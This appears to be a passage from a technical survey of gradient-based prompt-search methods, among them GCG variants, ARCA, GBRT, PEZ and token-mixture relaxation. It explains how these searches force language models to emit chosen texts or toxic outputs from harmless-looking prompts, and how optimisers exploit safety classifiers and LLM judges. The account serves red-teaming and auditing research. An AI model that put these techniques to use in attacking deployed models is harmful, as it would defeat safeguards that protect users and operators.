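Li, Guo and colleagues change how the gradient flows back through the network. Their first modification, LSGM, halves the part of the gradient that comes back through each block's computation. It does not change the part that comes back along the skip connection, which carries a copy of the block's input. To see why this helps, they changed one token of a prompt and recorded what each route carried. They then ran the model on the original prompt, replacing what one route carried with the recorded version, and repeated this for the other route. Replacing the skip connection's content affected the loss much more than replacing the computation's result, so the gradient along the skip connection seems to be the better guide to how swapping a token will affect the loss.

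Their second modification, LILA, replaces the gradient for a single token's internal vector at a middle layer. The replacement is the direction in which the search has moved that vector between the starting prompt and the current one, scaled to the gradient's length. The backward pass then continues to the input, so the ranking favours tokens that push the vector further the same way. This works only if the search has been moving in a useful direction.

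The idea behind LILA came from attacks on image classifiers, which replace the gradient for an entire layer. When Li, Guo and colleagues did this in a language model, the exact-match rate fell from 54% to 44%. When they replaced the gradient for only one token, it rose from 54% to 70%.

*TAO-Attack* scores candidates by direction and length in turn, rather than mixing the two in a single score. At each position, it first shortlists the $k$ tokens whose direction from the current token best matches the direction in which the loss falls fastest. It then samples tokens to test from this shortlist, favoring those with a larger predicted drop in loss. It also excludes the current token and gives each position an equal share of the tests.

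The second stage brings back some of the preference for distant tokens. In the earlier example with tokens a, b and c, a shortlist of two would contain a and c, which tie on direction. Because c is farther away, it has the larger predicted drop, so TAO would draw it more often than a, although c raises the loss and a lowers it. The exact tests would correct the mistake only if a was also drawn.

*Claudini* compares these changes on random targets at equal compute, after removing the parts of each method that apply only to safety-trained models. The table gives the average target loss over five models, first with default settings and then with settings that an automatic search tuned on one of the five, Qwen-2.5-7B. The momentum row is MAC, a GCG variant.

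| Change to GCG | Default settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| Several swaps per step | 3.88 | 3.20 |
| Momentum | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| LSGM and LILA together | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| Direction before length (TAO) | 3.26 | 3.46 |

All four variants beat plain GCG with default settings, but tuning plain GCG helped as much as switching to the best of them. After tuning, changing several tokens per step had almost no advantage, while momentum and the altered gradients still had a clear advantage. Differences in loss of a few tenths mean little, because losses on a single model typically had a standard deviation of 1 to 2.

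The separate results for LSGM and LILA show how much can depend on the model. With default settings, LSGM alone averaged 3.23, slightly better than the combination. LILA alone averaged 4.92, worse than plain GCG. It beat plain GCG only on Llama-2-7B, whose chat version Li, Guo and colleagues had studied when they developed LILA.

Faster-GCG did much worse than plain GCG, with an average loss of 10.83, although its distance penalty had improved how well the gradient ranked replacements in its developers' experiments. The penalty may not be to blame, because Faster-GCG also changes how the search chooses which replacements to test. Still, the result shows that a better ranking on one model is weak evidence that the whole method will work better on others.

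## ARCA and the joint search over prompt and output

AutoPrompt and GCG require a target text chosen in advance. An auditor who wants to know whether a model insults people in response to harmless prompts would have to guess the insults one by one, and for some of them no suitable prompt may exist. ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent) can also search without a fixed output. The auditor supplies a score for the kind of output wanted, and the search changes the prompt and output together until the model produces that output from the prompt under greedy decoding.

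### The auditing objective

Jones and colleagues call this score the auditing objective and write it $\phi(x, o)$ for a prompt $x$ and an output $o$. It can be a strict condition, such as 1 if $o$ equals a chosen text and 0 otherwise. It can also add up ratings from other models, such as how French the prompt is and how English the output is. The problem is then

$$\max_{x,\,o} \; \phi(x, o) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) = o,$$

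where $f(x)$ is again the greedy completion. Jones and colleagues replace the exact-match condition, which has no useful gradient, with a log probability:

$$\max_{x,\,o} \; \phi(x, o) + \lambda \log p(o \mid x).$$

The second term is the negative of the summed target loss, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. If the output is fixed, $\phi$ no longer affects the search and only the target loss remains. Forcing a given text is therefore a special case of this problem.

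The weight $\lambda$ sets how much of the behaviour the search will give up for a more probable output. Suppose one pair has $\phi = -2$ and a log probability of −6, while another has $\phi = -5$ and a log probability of −1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the first pair scores higher, at −5 against −5.5. With $\lambda = 1$, the second scores higher, at −6 against −8. A low weight can therefore select clear examples of the behaviour that the model is unlikely to write, while raising it too far can select likely completions that don't show the behaviour. To avoid both, ARCA stops early only when greedy decoding from $x$ gives exactly $o$ and $\phi$ exceeds a threshold.

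If the behaviour is rare, searching over prompts alone and scoring the model's greedy output is difficult, because nearly all prompts score equally badly and the scores don't show which are closer to success. In the joint search, the output can become an example of the behaviour before any prompt produces it. The output's log probability given the current prompt then measures how close that prompt is to producing it. The search can also change the output to suit the prompt, so if it can't find a prompt that produces one insult, it can replace a word and try for another.

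ARCA starts with random tokens in both the prompt and the output. It goes through the prompt one position at a time, then through the output, and repeats this for up to 50 rounds. At each position it shortlists 32 tokens and tests them as AutoPrompt does, but the way it computes the ranking differs in two respects.

### Splitting the score of an output token

The first change concerns output tokens. Suppose the search is considering token $v$ for position $i$ of an output with $n$ tokens. By the chain rule of probability, the log probability of the output is the sum of three parts:

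$$\underbrace{\sum_{j<i} \log p(o_j \mid x, o_{<j})}_{\text{does not depend on } v} \; + \; \underbrace{\log p(v \mid x, o_{<i})}_{\text{exact}} \; + \; \underbrace{\sum_{j>i} \log p(o_j \mid x, o_{<i}, v, o_{i+1}, \dots, o_{j-1})}_{\text{estimated}}$$

Here $o_{<i}$ stands for the output tokens before position $i$. The first part is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The second is the model's next-token probability at this position, which a single forward pass gives for the whole vocabulary. Only the third part, the effect of $v$ on the tokens after it, would need a separate run for each candidate, so ARCA estimates it with a gradient.

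An output token is both a target the model is supposed to predict and an input from which it predicts later tokens. A plain gradient with respect to the token's embedding covers only its role as an input, because changing the embedding at position $i$ can't change a prediction the model made before reading that position.

Take the prompt "She peeled the" and the output "old banana", and suppose that the search wants to replace "old". With invented numbers, the candidates might look like this:

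| Replacement | Its own log probability (exact) | Log probability of "banana" after it (estimated) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ripe | −2.0 | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| yellow | −4.5 | −0.7 | −5.2 |
| hard | −2.5 | −5.0 | −7.5 |

Ranking by the gradient alone uses the third column and puts "yellow" first, although the model is unlikely to write "yellow" after this prompt. ARCA ranks by the sum, which puts "ripe" first.

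The extreme case is the last output token, "banana". No tokens follow it, so the third part of the formula is empty and the gradient of the log probability is exactly zero. AutoPrompt ranks the candidates at every position by such a gradient, which here gives no information about which tokens the model is likely to write. At most, AutoPrompt can rank them by $\phi$, which gives the same shortlist whatever the prompt, while ARCA still uses the exact probabilities.

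ARCA's correction also follows from the one-hot notation. The token's own log probability is the dot product of its one-hot vector and the vector of next-token log probabilities, so the derivative with respect to the entry for $v$ is $\log p(v \mid x, o_{<i})$. A one-hot gradient that covered both roles of the token would therefore include the term that ARCA adds.

### Averaging gradients over random tokens

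The second change applies to prompt tokens as well. ARCA replaces the current token with each of several random tokens $v_1, \dots, v_k$ and averages the resulting gradients, rather than using a single gradient at the current token. It then ranks candidates by the dot product of their embeddings with the average gradient. The $k$ runs fit into one batch. Jones and colleagues used $k = 32$.

In the earlier toy example, with the loss $x^2 + (y - 0.5)^2$, the gradient at the current token u ranked the worst token, c, first. Averaging the gradients at all four tokens gives (−0.5, 0). In the two score columns below, lower is better:

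| Token | Gradient at this token | Score from the gradient at u | Score from the average | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = (1, 0) | (2, −1) | 2 | −0.5 | 1.25 |
| a = (0, 0) | (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| b = (1, 2) | (2, 3) | 0 | −0.5 | 3.25 |
| c = (−3, 0) | (−6, −1) | −6 | 1.5 | 9.25 |

Token c moves from first place to last because the loss slopes steeply the other way at c, and the gradient there outweighs the others in the average. But the best token, a, still ranks behind b. The gradient at u correctly predicted that moving towards a would lower the loss, and averaging has lost that local information. The search would still find a by testing two replacements, whereas it might need to test three if it used only the gradient at u.

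Jones and colleagues conjecture that averaging also makes the estimate less noisy. Their evidence that averaging helps comes from searches with a fixed target, where ARCA found prompts that made the model produce the target more often than AutoPrompt did, both for toxic comments and for the names of US senators. Averaging is the only difference in how the two methods rank tokens in these searches, because the output doesn't change and prompt tokens have no exact term when the objective leaves out the probability of the prompt.

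In the comparison, both methods had 32 tests per position and up to 50 rounds, but they did not use equal compute. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, ARCA's 32 gradients take about as much compute as 96 forward passes. Including the tests, each update of a prompt token takes the equivalent of about 128 forward passes, compared with 35 for AutoPrompt. Some of ARCA's advantage could therefore come from using more compute per update, though Jones and colleagues report that its searches consistently finished much sooner.

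ARCA also did better than the standard version of GCG in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024). The paper tested both on a 1.4-billion-parameter model from a 2023 competition, whose organisers had trained it to produce fixed texts in response to hidden triggers. ARCA's published code scored 0.358 and GCG's 0.068, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely the model's output resembled the target. But the winning team's version of GCG scored 0.987, so adapting a method to the task mattered far more here than choosing ARCA over GCG.

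### Harmless prompts with toxic outputs

Jones and colleagues tested the joint search on the 762-million-parameter GPT-2 and on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. In the first experiment they looked for harmless prompts that lead to toxic outputs, without specifying the outputs. A classifier rated each token of the vocabulary by itself for the probability $p_{\text{tox}}$ that it is toxic, and the auditing objective added up the logarithms:

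$$\phi(x, o) = \sum_i \log\big(1 - p_{\text{tox}}(x_i)\big) + \sum_i \log p_{\text{tox}}(o_i).$$

A pair counted as a success if greedy decoding from the prompt produced the output, every prompt token had a toxicity below 0.01, and at least one output token had a toxicity above 0.5. The prompt and output differed in length by at most one token.

ARCA found such pairs at every combination of lengths on both models, and AutoPrompt never found one. The caption to the results gives 200 random restarts, but the main text describes five runs per method. No successes in 200 runs would suggest a true success rate below about 1.5% for a given setting, while none in five runs would be compatible with a rate as high as 45%. But AutoPrompt failed in all of the many settings tested, which makes a high rate implausible even if each had only five runs.

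Jones and colleagues attribute the gap to the exact term. They changed the ranking in both ways at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate that term's effect. But averaging alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because with fixed targets, where only averaging matters, AutoPrompt still succeeded, though less often than ARCA.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to AutoPrompt, which Shin and colleagues didn't design to change outputs. An auditor could instead write a list of toxic texts, run AutoPrompt on each, and add a penalty for toxic prompt tokens. The joint search doesn't need the list, which helps most when the auditor can't anticipate the failures. In further runs, Jones and colleagues made the prompt begin with a celebrity's name and added a term that favours fluent text. GPT-2 completed some of the resulting prompts with accusations of serious crimes.

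### Why the toxicity score rates single words

Rating tokens one at a time is crude, because it ignores how words combine. Jones and colleagues chose it because they found that when the objective used neural toxicity classifiers directly, ARCA returned texts that the classifier rated as toxic but that didn't show the intended behaviour. Word-level scores are harder to exploit, because a word's rating doesn't depend on the words around it. They also save compute, because the program can rate the whole vocabulary once in advance and then look up the exact value of $\phi$ for every candidate.

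But this score also has errors. The published list of toxic completions about celebrities and other subjects includes "bull elephant" and "black hole", the latter after a prompt containing the words "quantum predicted miniature". The score can also miss outputs that are offensive only as a whole. Using fixed targets, Jones and colleagues found the completion "people are the worst", which contains no toxic word.

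### French and German prompts with English outputs

In the second experiment, Jones and colleagues looked for French or German prompts that GPT-2 continues in English. A language-identification model gave each token a probability of belonging to each of 176 languages, and the objective again summed the logarithms of these probabilities over individual tokens. A search succeeded if the prompt tokens averaged above 0.5 for French or German and the output tokens averaged above 0.5 for English. The search excluded punctuation because its language ratings were unreliable.

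Across 200 restarts, ARCA found some pairs at every length, and AutoPrompt found none. ARCA failed more often than it had with toxicity. Jones and colleagues suggest that prompts which make a model switch languages are harder to find.

Many of the pairs the paper lists don't show a switch from French or German to English. GPT-2 continued "une" with "asiness", "trop" with "ical cycl" and "par" with "allelism". These prompts are French words, but they are also the beginnings of "uneasiness", "tropical" and "parallelism", so the model was finishing an English word. Other "French" prompts use words that also exist in English, such as "tenant", "chef" and "latitude". One "German" prompt, "albeit sow", is also English, and GPT-2 continued it with "the seeds".

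Jones and colleagues acknowledge that some prompts are ungrammatical or lack spaces, but still count them as cases where the language changes abruptly. The word-level score does change abruptly, but for the pairs above, the search more likely found tokens that the language model treats as English and the scoring model labels as French or German. These results are good evidence that ARCA can optimise an objective on which AutoPrompt fails completely, but much weaker evidence that GPT-2 switches languages.

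### Other ways to search for an output

In *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024) have the model generate its output during the search instead of optimizing the output as a separate variable. A safety classifier rates the output, and the gradient of the rating flows back through the classifier and the whole output to the prompt. Choosing a single token at each step would interrupt the gradient, so their method, GBRT, passes on a weighted mixture of tokens.

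This makes $\lambda$ unnecessary, because the response always comes from the current prompt. But the gradient has to pass through every step of generation, and a response built from mixtures may differ from the one the model writes with real tokens. The method also needs a classifier that accepts mixtures and lets gradients through. Wichers and colleagues ran it on a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's dialogue model LaMDA, with six-token prompts and four-token responses during the search.

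Another option is to find the output first and then the prompt. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury et al., 2025) does this with trained models instead of a gradient search over tokens. The auditor describes the behaviour in words, such as supporting the misconception that veins look blue because their blood lacks oxygen. One model learns to write responses that fit the description, as judged by a verifier model. A second model learns to write prompts that make the audited model give those responses.

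Their results support the case for searching over outputs as well as prompts. They compared this two-stage method with a one-stage version that trained the prompt-writing model directly on the verifier's score. They measured the average log probability that the verifier gave to the desired verdict. The one-stage version scored −1.13 (a typical probability of about 0.32), no better than the model before this training, while the two-stage version scored −0.70 (about 0.50). The two-stage prompts also scored slightly better than the original prompts behind the test cases, which scored −0.77. However, the same kind of verifier score also guided the training, so some of the gain may come from learning which prompts the verifier scores highly.

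Unlike ARCA, the two-stage method can't adjust a response once the search for its prompt has begun, so the first stage could choose a response that no prompt produces. To make this less likely, the first model's training penalises responses that have low probability as text under the audited model. *NonTextual Target Attack* (2025) describes a method closer to ARCA, a gradient search that improves a response and a prompt in turn.

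Recent audits often start from a named behaviour and don't use gradients. *CALM* takes up the goal of finding harmless inputs with toxic outputs, but for models that the auditor can only query. Bloom, a tool from Anthropic, generates test scenarios for a behaviour and reports the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10 for that behaviour. *BLOOM-WILT* adds a search over both questions and outputs. An auditor model revises its questions after seeing earlier scores, and a second component works on the outputs. Across four models and eight behaviours, it found more of the behaviour than the basic auditor in 30 of 32 cases, with outputs that were no less probable. It also changed which models ranked as safest, so a comparison between models can depend on how hard the auditor searches.

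### When the search exploits the score

When the target text is fixed, there is no score to exploit, because the model either writes the text or doesn't. When the search also chooses the output, a computer can still check exactly whether the prompt produces it, but the search relies on $\phi$ to judge whether the output shows the behaviour. If $\phi$ gives a harmless text a high score, that text counts as just as good a solution as a real failure, and it may be easier to find.

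Jones and colleagues argue that false positives do little harm in an audit as long as the search also finds real problems. By contrast, when the same classifier is used to block a deployed model's outputs, every false positive withholds an acceptable answer. The argument holds if someone reads the results and real failures are common enough to find among them. But an optimiser searches for high scores, so the share of false positives among its results can be far higher than the classifier's error rate on ordinary text.

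The experiments by Wichers and colleagues show how large the effect can be. They produced 200 prompts with each version of their method and counted those that were distinct and drew an unsafe response. They then repeated the count with a larger classifier that had played no part in the search:

| Classifier used for the count | Search classifier saw prompt and response | Search classifier saw only the response |
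|---|---|---|
| The one used in the search, reading both | 71% | 24% |
| Independent, reading both | 33% | 42% |
| Independent, reading only the response | 12% | 57% |

In the first version, the success rate fell by more than half when a different classifier judged the responses, and to 12% when that classifier wasn't given the prompt. The search had often produced prompts so offensive that the classifier rated harmless responses as unsafe. Some responses were only fragments of web-page code. Withholding the prompt from the classifier during the search removed this shortcut, and the responses then held up better when judged independently.

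A version that trained a model to write the prompts took another shortcut and produced only German ones. Wichers and colleagues suspect that the classifier, which was trained mostly on English, mistakenly rated some German responses as unsafe. Translating the responses into English before rating them lowered the share rated unsafe from 24% to 19%.

Using a large language model as the judge doesn't solve the problem. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues saw some of their trained models exploit such judges. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge rewarded certain keywords, so an optimiser rewrote a prompt to make every answer open with a paragraph full of them. The judge had agreed with human labels in 80% of cases on the 15 software projects used to tune it, but in only 51.9% on the full set of 54, so a check on a small sample can make a judge look much more reliable than it is.

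Trying many outputs also makes it more likely that a judge's error will count as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points this out for methods that keep whichever response the judge rates as most harmful. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of harmless responses and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among 25 harmless responses would be about 40%. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues count a behaviour as found if any of 25 attempts succeeds, so even rare mistakes by the judge could noticeably raise their reported success rates of 81% to 85%.

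## PEZ and the projection of embeddings onto real tokens

AutoPrompt, GCG and ARCA always work on a prompt made of real tokens and use the gradient only to choose which swaps to test. PEZ instead gives each prompt position a free vector, which can lie anywhere in embedding space, and uses the gradient to move it in a direction that lowers the loss. People can only type real tokens, so the program must eventually replace each free vector with the embedding of the nearest token. This step is called projection, or rounding, and methods that use free vectors differ mainly in when they do it.

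### Rounding once at the end

The simplest plan is to optimise the free vectors until the loss is low, then round them to real tokens. This often fails badly. He and Glass forced responses with free vectors, but none of those responses still appeared after rounding.

Rounding picks the closest token, which may not be the one with the most similar effect. Suppose the loss is $100x^2 + y^2$, which is lowest at (0, 0), and the vocabulary has one token at (0.5, 0) and another at (0, 2). The search ends at (0, 0) and rounds to the first token, which is four times as close. That token has a loss of 25, while the other has a loss of 4. This can happen because a model can be far more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others, and distance weights all directions equally.

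Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the tokens nearest to free vectors can reveal little about what the vectors do. They trained free vectors to make GPT-2 perform five classification tasks, and added a penalty that pulled the vectors towards one of 62 chosen texts, which were definitions of other tasks or random sentences. On average, accuracy fell by about 2% or less, and rounding each vector to its nearest token gave a text that shared 86% to 98% of its words with the chosen one, depending on the task.

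The same irrelevant sentence can therefore be the nearest text to prompts for several different tasks, so rounding discards what makes each prompt work. Khashabi and colleagues deliberately searched for such prompts, starting from the chosen text, so their result doesn't show how often an ordinary search ends near unrelated words. The effect was stronger in larger models and weaker in very short prompts. With four tokens, the vectors could not both stay close to the text and keep their accuracy.

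### Rounding after every step

Another plan is to round after each step, so that the search never leaves the real tokens. With step size $\gamma$, the update is

$$p \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}\big(p - \gamma \nabla L(p)\big),$$

where Proj replaces a vector with the nearest token's embedding. Take the earlier toy example again, with the loss $x^2 + (y - 0.5)^2$ and the tokens u = (1, 0), a = (0, 0), b = (1, 2) and c = (−3, 0). The gradient at u is (2, −1), so a step of size 0.1 leads to (0.8, 0.1). The nearest token is still u, and rounding moves the search back to (1, 0). Every later step is identical, so the search stays at u for ever.

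A larger step size, anywhere between 0.25 and 1.25, takes the search straight to a, the best token, and keeps it there. Above 1.25, the search overshoots to c, the worst. In a real model, the range that works depends on how far apart the tokens are, and Wen and colleagues found that the best step sizes for this kind of search varied greatly between models.

### The PEZ loop

PEZ keeps the free vector and uses the rounded one only to compute the gradient:

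1. Start each free vector at the embedding of a randomly chosen token.
2. Find the real token nearest to each free vector.
3. Run the model forward and backward on these real tokens to get the gradient at each position.
4. Subtract the gradient, times the step size, from the free vectors.
5. Repeat from step 2, and round the free vectors one last time at the end.

In symbols, the update is

$$p \leftarrow p - \gamma \nabla L\big(\mathrm{Proj}(p)\big).$$

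Small steps now add up, because rounding no longer erases them. In the toy example, again with a step size of 0.1, the search runs as follows:

| Steps taken | Free vector | Nearest token | Loss at that token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | u | 1.25 |
| 1 | (0.8, 0.1) | u | 1.25 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.2) | u | 1.25 |
| 3 | (0.4, 0.3) | a | 0.25 |
| 10 | (0.4, 1.0) | a | 0.25 |
| 11 | (0.4, 1.1) | b | 3.25 |
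| 12 | (0.2, 0.8) | a | 0.25 |

PEZ reaches the best token, a, at the third step but doesn't stay there. The loss is lowest at (0, 0.5), where there is no token, so the gradient at a is not zero and keeps pushing the free vector upwards. At step 11 the vector comes closer to b than to a. The gradient at b then sends it back, and the drift begins again. By step 57 the search has also reached c. From then on it repeats the same twelve steps, with eight at a, three at b and one at c.

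The published procedure returns the last prompt, which in this cycle would be worse than *a* one time in three. As with GCG, a program should instead save the best prompt found. This takes no extra model runs, because PEZ already computes each prompt's true loss when it runs the model on real tokens at every step.

### Where the idea came from

PEZ adapts a method for training quantised neural networks, whose weights may take only a few values, such as −1 and 1. These networks need less memory and simpler arithmetic, but training them has the same problem with small steps. *BinaryConnect* (2015) proposed using binary weights in the forward and backward passes while accumulating the updates in a full-precision copy. PEZ uses the same update, with Proj as the rounding function.

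In *Training Quantized Nets*, Li, De and colleagues (2017) compared the options mathematically. They note that if weights are rounded to the nearest allowed value after every update, and the updates are much smaller than the gap between values, the weights may never change. They also studied random rounding, which sometimes rounds a small update up to the full gap. The weights then move, but making the updates smaller only slows the search. With a full-precision copy, smaller updates also made the search concentrate on better solutions in a one-dimensional test problem. Tom Goldstein co-authored both this paper and the PEZ paper.

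The theory offers only limited assurance for prompts. Li, De and colleagues proved convergence only for convex losses, where any local minimum is also a global one, and only for the average of the full-precision vectors. They warn that the rounded weights may never converge. *Demystifying and Generalizing BinaryConnect* (Dockhorn, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes the method as a special case of dual averaging, an older technique that chooses each new point from the accumulated gradients of all earlier ones.

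An average is of little use here, as the toy example shows. The average position of the visited tokens over the repeating twelve steps is exactly (0, 0.5), the lowest point of the loss, but an average of tokens isn't a token, so nobody can type it into a prompt. Tokens are also much coarser than quantised weights, because swapping one token changes all 768 coordinates of a GPT-2 small embedding at once.

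### Prompts for images

Wen and colleagues built PEZ mainly to find a text prompt that makes an image generator produce something like a given picture. Running the generator at every step would take too long, so they used CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors and gives matching pairs similar directions. They searched for the prompt whose CLIP vector was closest in direction to the picture's. To judge a prompt, they generated images from it with Stable Diffusion and compared them with the original picture, using a larger version of CLIP that they had not used in the search.

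On 100 pictures from LAION, a collection of web images, PEZ's eight-token prompts reached an average similarity of 0.697. The popular tool CLIP Interrogator scored 0.707, but its prompts had about 77 tokens, and it relied on an image-captioning model and a bank of over 100,000 phrases. When Wen and colleagues limited it to eight tokens, it scored 0.539.

The advantage over rounding after every step was much smaller. That method scored 0.689, so it hadn't frozen. Free vectors without rounding did far worse, at 0.408, although the image generator uses the same text encoder as the version of CLIP that guided the search. They had probably adapted to peculiarities of the CLIP score that don't affect the generator. Restricting the search to real tokens seems to have helped here, because it left fewer ways to raise the score without describing the picture.

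Longer prompts had a milder form of the same problem. Adding tokens kept lowering the CLIP loss during the search, but beyond about 16 tokens the generated images stopped getting closer to the original.

### Prompts for text classification

In a second set of experiments, Wen and colleagues searched for ten tokens that help GPT-2 Large classify a text when placed before it. The table gives the model's accuracy on film reviews (positive or negative) and news articles (four topics).

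| Prompt | Film reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template only | 80.8% | 58.3% |
| Rounding after every step | 87.6% | 74.4% |
| Rounding after every step, with random noise | 88.3% | 74.6% |
| PEZ | 88.1% | 77.1% |
| Free vectors, never rounded | 93.4% | 92.8% |

On news articles, PEZ did better than rounding after every step, and on film reviews it did about as well. The competing methods used step sizes of 1 to 10, while PEZ used 0.1 to 0.5. This fits the toy example, in which rounding after every step works once the steps are large enough. PEZ's main benefit may therefore be that it needs less tuning. Free vectors did much better than PEZ on news articles, which shows how much restricting the search to real tokens can hurt performance.

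Wen and colleagues call the second method in the table "AutoPrompt-SGD", but unlike AutoPrompt it doesn't test any candidate tokens. They thought full testing would take too much computation. Their results therefore don't show whether PEZ beats a search that tests candidate tokens.

Prompts made of real tokens can also transfer between models, whereas free vectors fit only one model's embedding space. PEZ prompts found on GPT-2 Large, with an added term for fluent wording, raised the accuracy of OPT-6.7B on film reviews from 58.7% to 72.4%.

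### A comparison of optimisers on image prompts

*Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* compared PEZ with searches that, unlike PEZ, test their token swaps. The study generated ten images from each of 100 human-written Stable Diffusion prompts, then ran every method on each image to find a prompt for it. PEZ, GCG and random search each ran for 3,000 steps, using the CLIP score as the objective. AutoDAN, which builds a prompt one token at a time, ran for 16 steps. Two further methods used no gradients: BLIP-2, which writes captions, and PRISM, in which a language model that can read images repeatedly revises its prompt after seeing the results.

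The main test compared images from the new prompts with images from the original prompt. One measure was FID, a distance between two sets of images, so lower is better. PRISM scored 262, BLIP-2 270 and PEZ 280. The original prompts themselves scored 210, because each one produces different images every time. GCG did worse than PEZ and about as well as random search. The paper also measured how similar the new prompts were in meaning to the originals, and the order was similar. PRISM scored 0.440, BLIP-2 0.397 and PEZ 0.346, with GCG and random search lower.

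PEZ achieved this with far fewer model runs. It tests one prompt per step, or 3,000 in total, whereas GCG tests about 1.5 million. GCG and random search found prompts close to their best within about 25 steps and then hardly improved. PEZ improved more slowly but for longer, and its score swung widely. As in the toy example, its average prompt was much worse than its best, so it depended heavily on keeping the best prompt it found.

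The results also cast doubt on the CLIP score as a goal. The captioner scored lower than all the optimisers, yet its prompts produced images closer to the originals. Someone who just wants a good image prompt would do better with a captioner than with any of these searches.

### Why exact strings are harder

PEZ performs poorly when the target is an exact string. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* notes that GCG beats PEZ on language models but loses to it on images, and does not identify the cause.

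Part of the answer is that the order changes less than it seems to. GCG was already slightly ahead of PEZ on the CLIP score, which both methods were optimising. PEZ led only on measures that neither method optimised, such as the resemblance between generated images. When the goal is an exact string, the target loss is a much closer measure of success, so a method gains little from finding prompts that also do well on other measures.

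A second explanation is that many prompts can achieve a high similarity score, but few make a model produce every token of a target text. The fixed template alone classified 80.8% of film reviews correctly, so a search on that task starts close to success. On average, only about one in 10^14 ten-token GPT-2 prompts produces a given three-token text. Random search found image prompts nearly as good as its best within 25 steps, which suggests that reasonably good ones are common. Wen and colleagues also replaced long image prompts with three or four tokens and still got images with much the same content.

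But this explanation is incomplete, because other gradient methods can handle narrow targets. Skapars and colleagues gave PEZ and SODA the same objective and up to 100,000 steps each to recover random prompts of up to ten tokens from the model's output probabilities. SODA recovered 79.5% of the prompts, four times as many as the next-best method, so PEZ recovered at most a fifth. SODA also searches continuously, so neither the scarcity of solutions nor continuous search itself can explain PEZ's failures.

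PEZ's constant drifting probably matters too. In the toy example, once the cycle has begun, the single position holds its best token in two thirds of the steps. If 20 positions drifted this way independently, they would all hold their best tokens in only about one step in 3,300. A similarity score can still be high when two thirds of the tokens are right, but a single wrong token may prevent an exact match. GCG can fix a nearly correct prompt one token at a time, while PEZ may lose some good tokens as it gains others.

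Real positions aren't independent, so the figure is only an illustration. But it suggests why saving the best prompt helps PEZ much more on images than on exact strings: a long run passes through many good prompts but may never reach a perfect one.

### Later ways of projecting

*Prompting Hard or Hardly Prompting* (Mahajan, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) introduced PH2P, which keeps essentially the same loop as PEZ but takes its gradient from the image generator instead of CLIP. The generator removes noise from an image in many stages, and PH2P uses only the noisier stages, where the prompt has the most influence. It also replaces the usual optimiser, Adam, with L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients.

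On photographs, PH2P reached a similarity of 0.77, against 0.72 for PEZ. Its similarity fell to 0.65 with Adam and to 0.72 with all the noise stages included, so the improvement came from the optimiser and the choice of stages. Mahajan and colleagues call their scheme "delayed projection", but it still rounds embeddings to real tokens before every gradient, as PEZ does.

The gain takes a lot of computing time. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, measured 191 seconds per image for PEZ and 35,293 seconds (almost ten hours) for PH2P. VGD, which writes prompts with a language model and needs no gradients, took 16 seconds and scored higher than both on nearly every comparison of image similarity. *EDITOR* (2025) keeps the gradient search but starts it from an image caption. A trained model then converts the optimised vectors into text, instead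 of choosing the nearest token at each position separately.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, projected each optimised vector onto real tokens only after its optimisation had finished. Their search tried to recover a text from the internal vectors that GPT-2's last layer had produced for it, one per token. For each position in turn, the search optimised a free vector without rounding until it closely reproduced the given internal vector or ran out of steps. It then looked up the nearest real tokens and ran the model on them in order of distance until one reproduced the internal vector.

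With up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 tokens to test per position, this recovered 66.9% of ten-token texts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 tokens, it recovered 97.5%. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the improvement to testing more tokens, but a separate run with 2,000 steps and only 2,000 tokens recovered about 84%, so the extra steps probably account for a large part of the improvement.

Most of the errors involved very common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and" and the comma. Their embeddings lie close together, so a free vector that stops slightly off target can easily be nearest to the wrong token. The embeddings of rarer words are further apart, so rounding recovers those words more reliably. The same weakness spoils rounding at the end of other searches, but here the program can test one token after another and identify the right one.

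Even in this favourable setting, delayed rounding was slower than SIPIT, the method from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), which rounds at every step. SIPIT avoids freezing because it rules out each token it has tried and moves on to the next nearest. It recovered all of the same 100 texts, taking 0.65 seconds per token. The delayed version took 17.8 seconds per token to recover 73%, and 30.6 seconds per token to recover 96%.

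Both methods need a separate internal vector for each position, which lets them determine one token before starting on the next. A target text can't be used to check prompt tokens individually in this way. Testing every combination of the 10,000 nearest tokens at each of 20 positions would take 10^80 runs of the model.

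## Searching over weighted mixtures of tokens

PEZ lets each prompt position hold any vector. Another group of methods restricts each position to a weighted mixture of real tokens, such as 70% "cat", 20% "dog" and 10% "the". This is called relaxation because the search relaxes the rule that each position holds exactly one token. It restores the rule at the end.

The weights at position $i$ form a probability vector $\pi_i$, with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. No entry is negative, and they add up to 1. The model reads the weighted average of the tokens' embeddings:

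$$e(\pi_i) = \sum_{v \in V} \pi_{i,v} \, e_v.$$

If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, the mixture is the ordinary embedding of a single token. Other weights blend several tokens, so gradient descent can shift weight smoothly from one token to another. The gradient for the weight of token $v$ is $e_v \cdot g$, which GCG also uses to rank replacements. It is much more accurate here because each step changes the weights only slightly, while GCG replaces a whole token.

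### Why a good mixture can make a bad prompt

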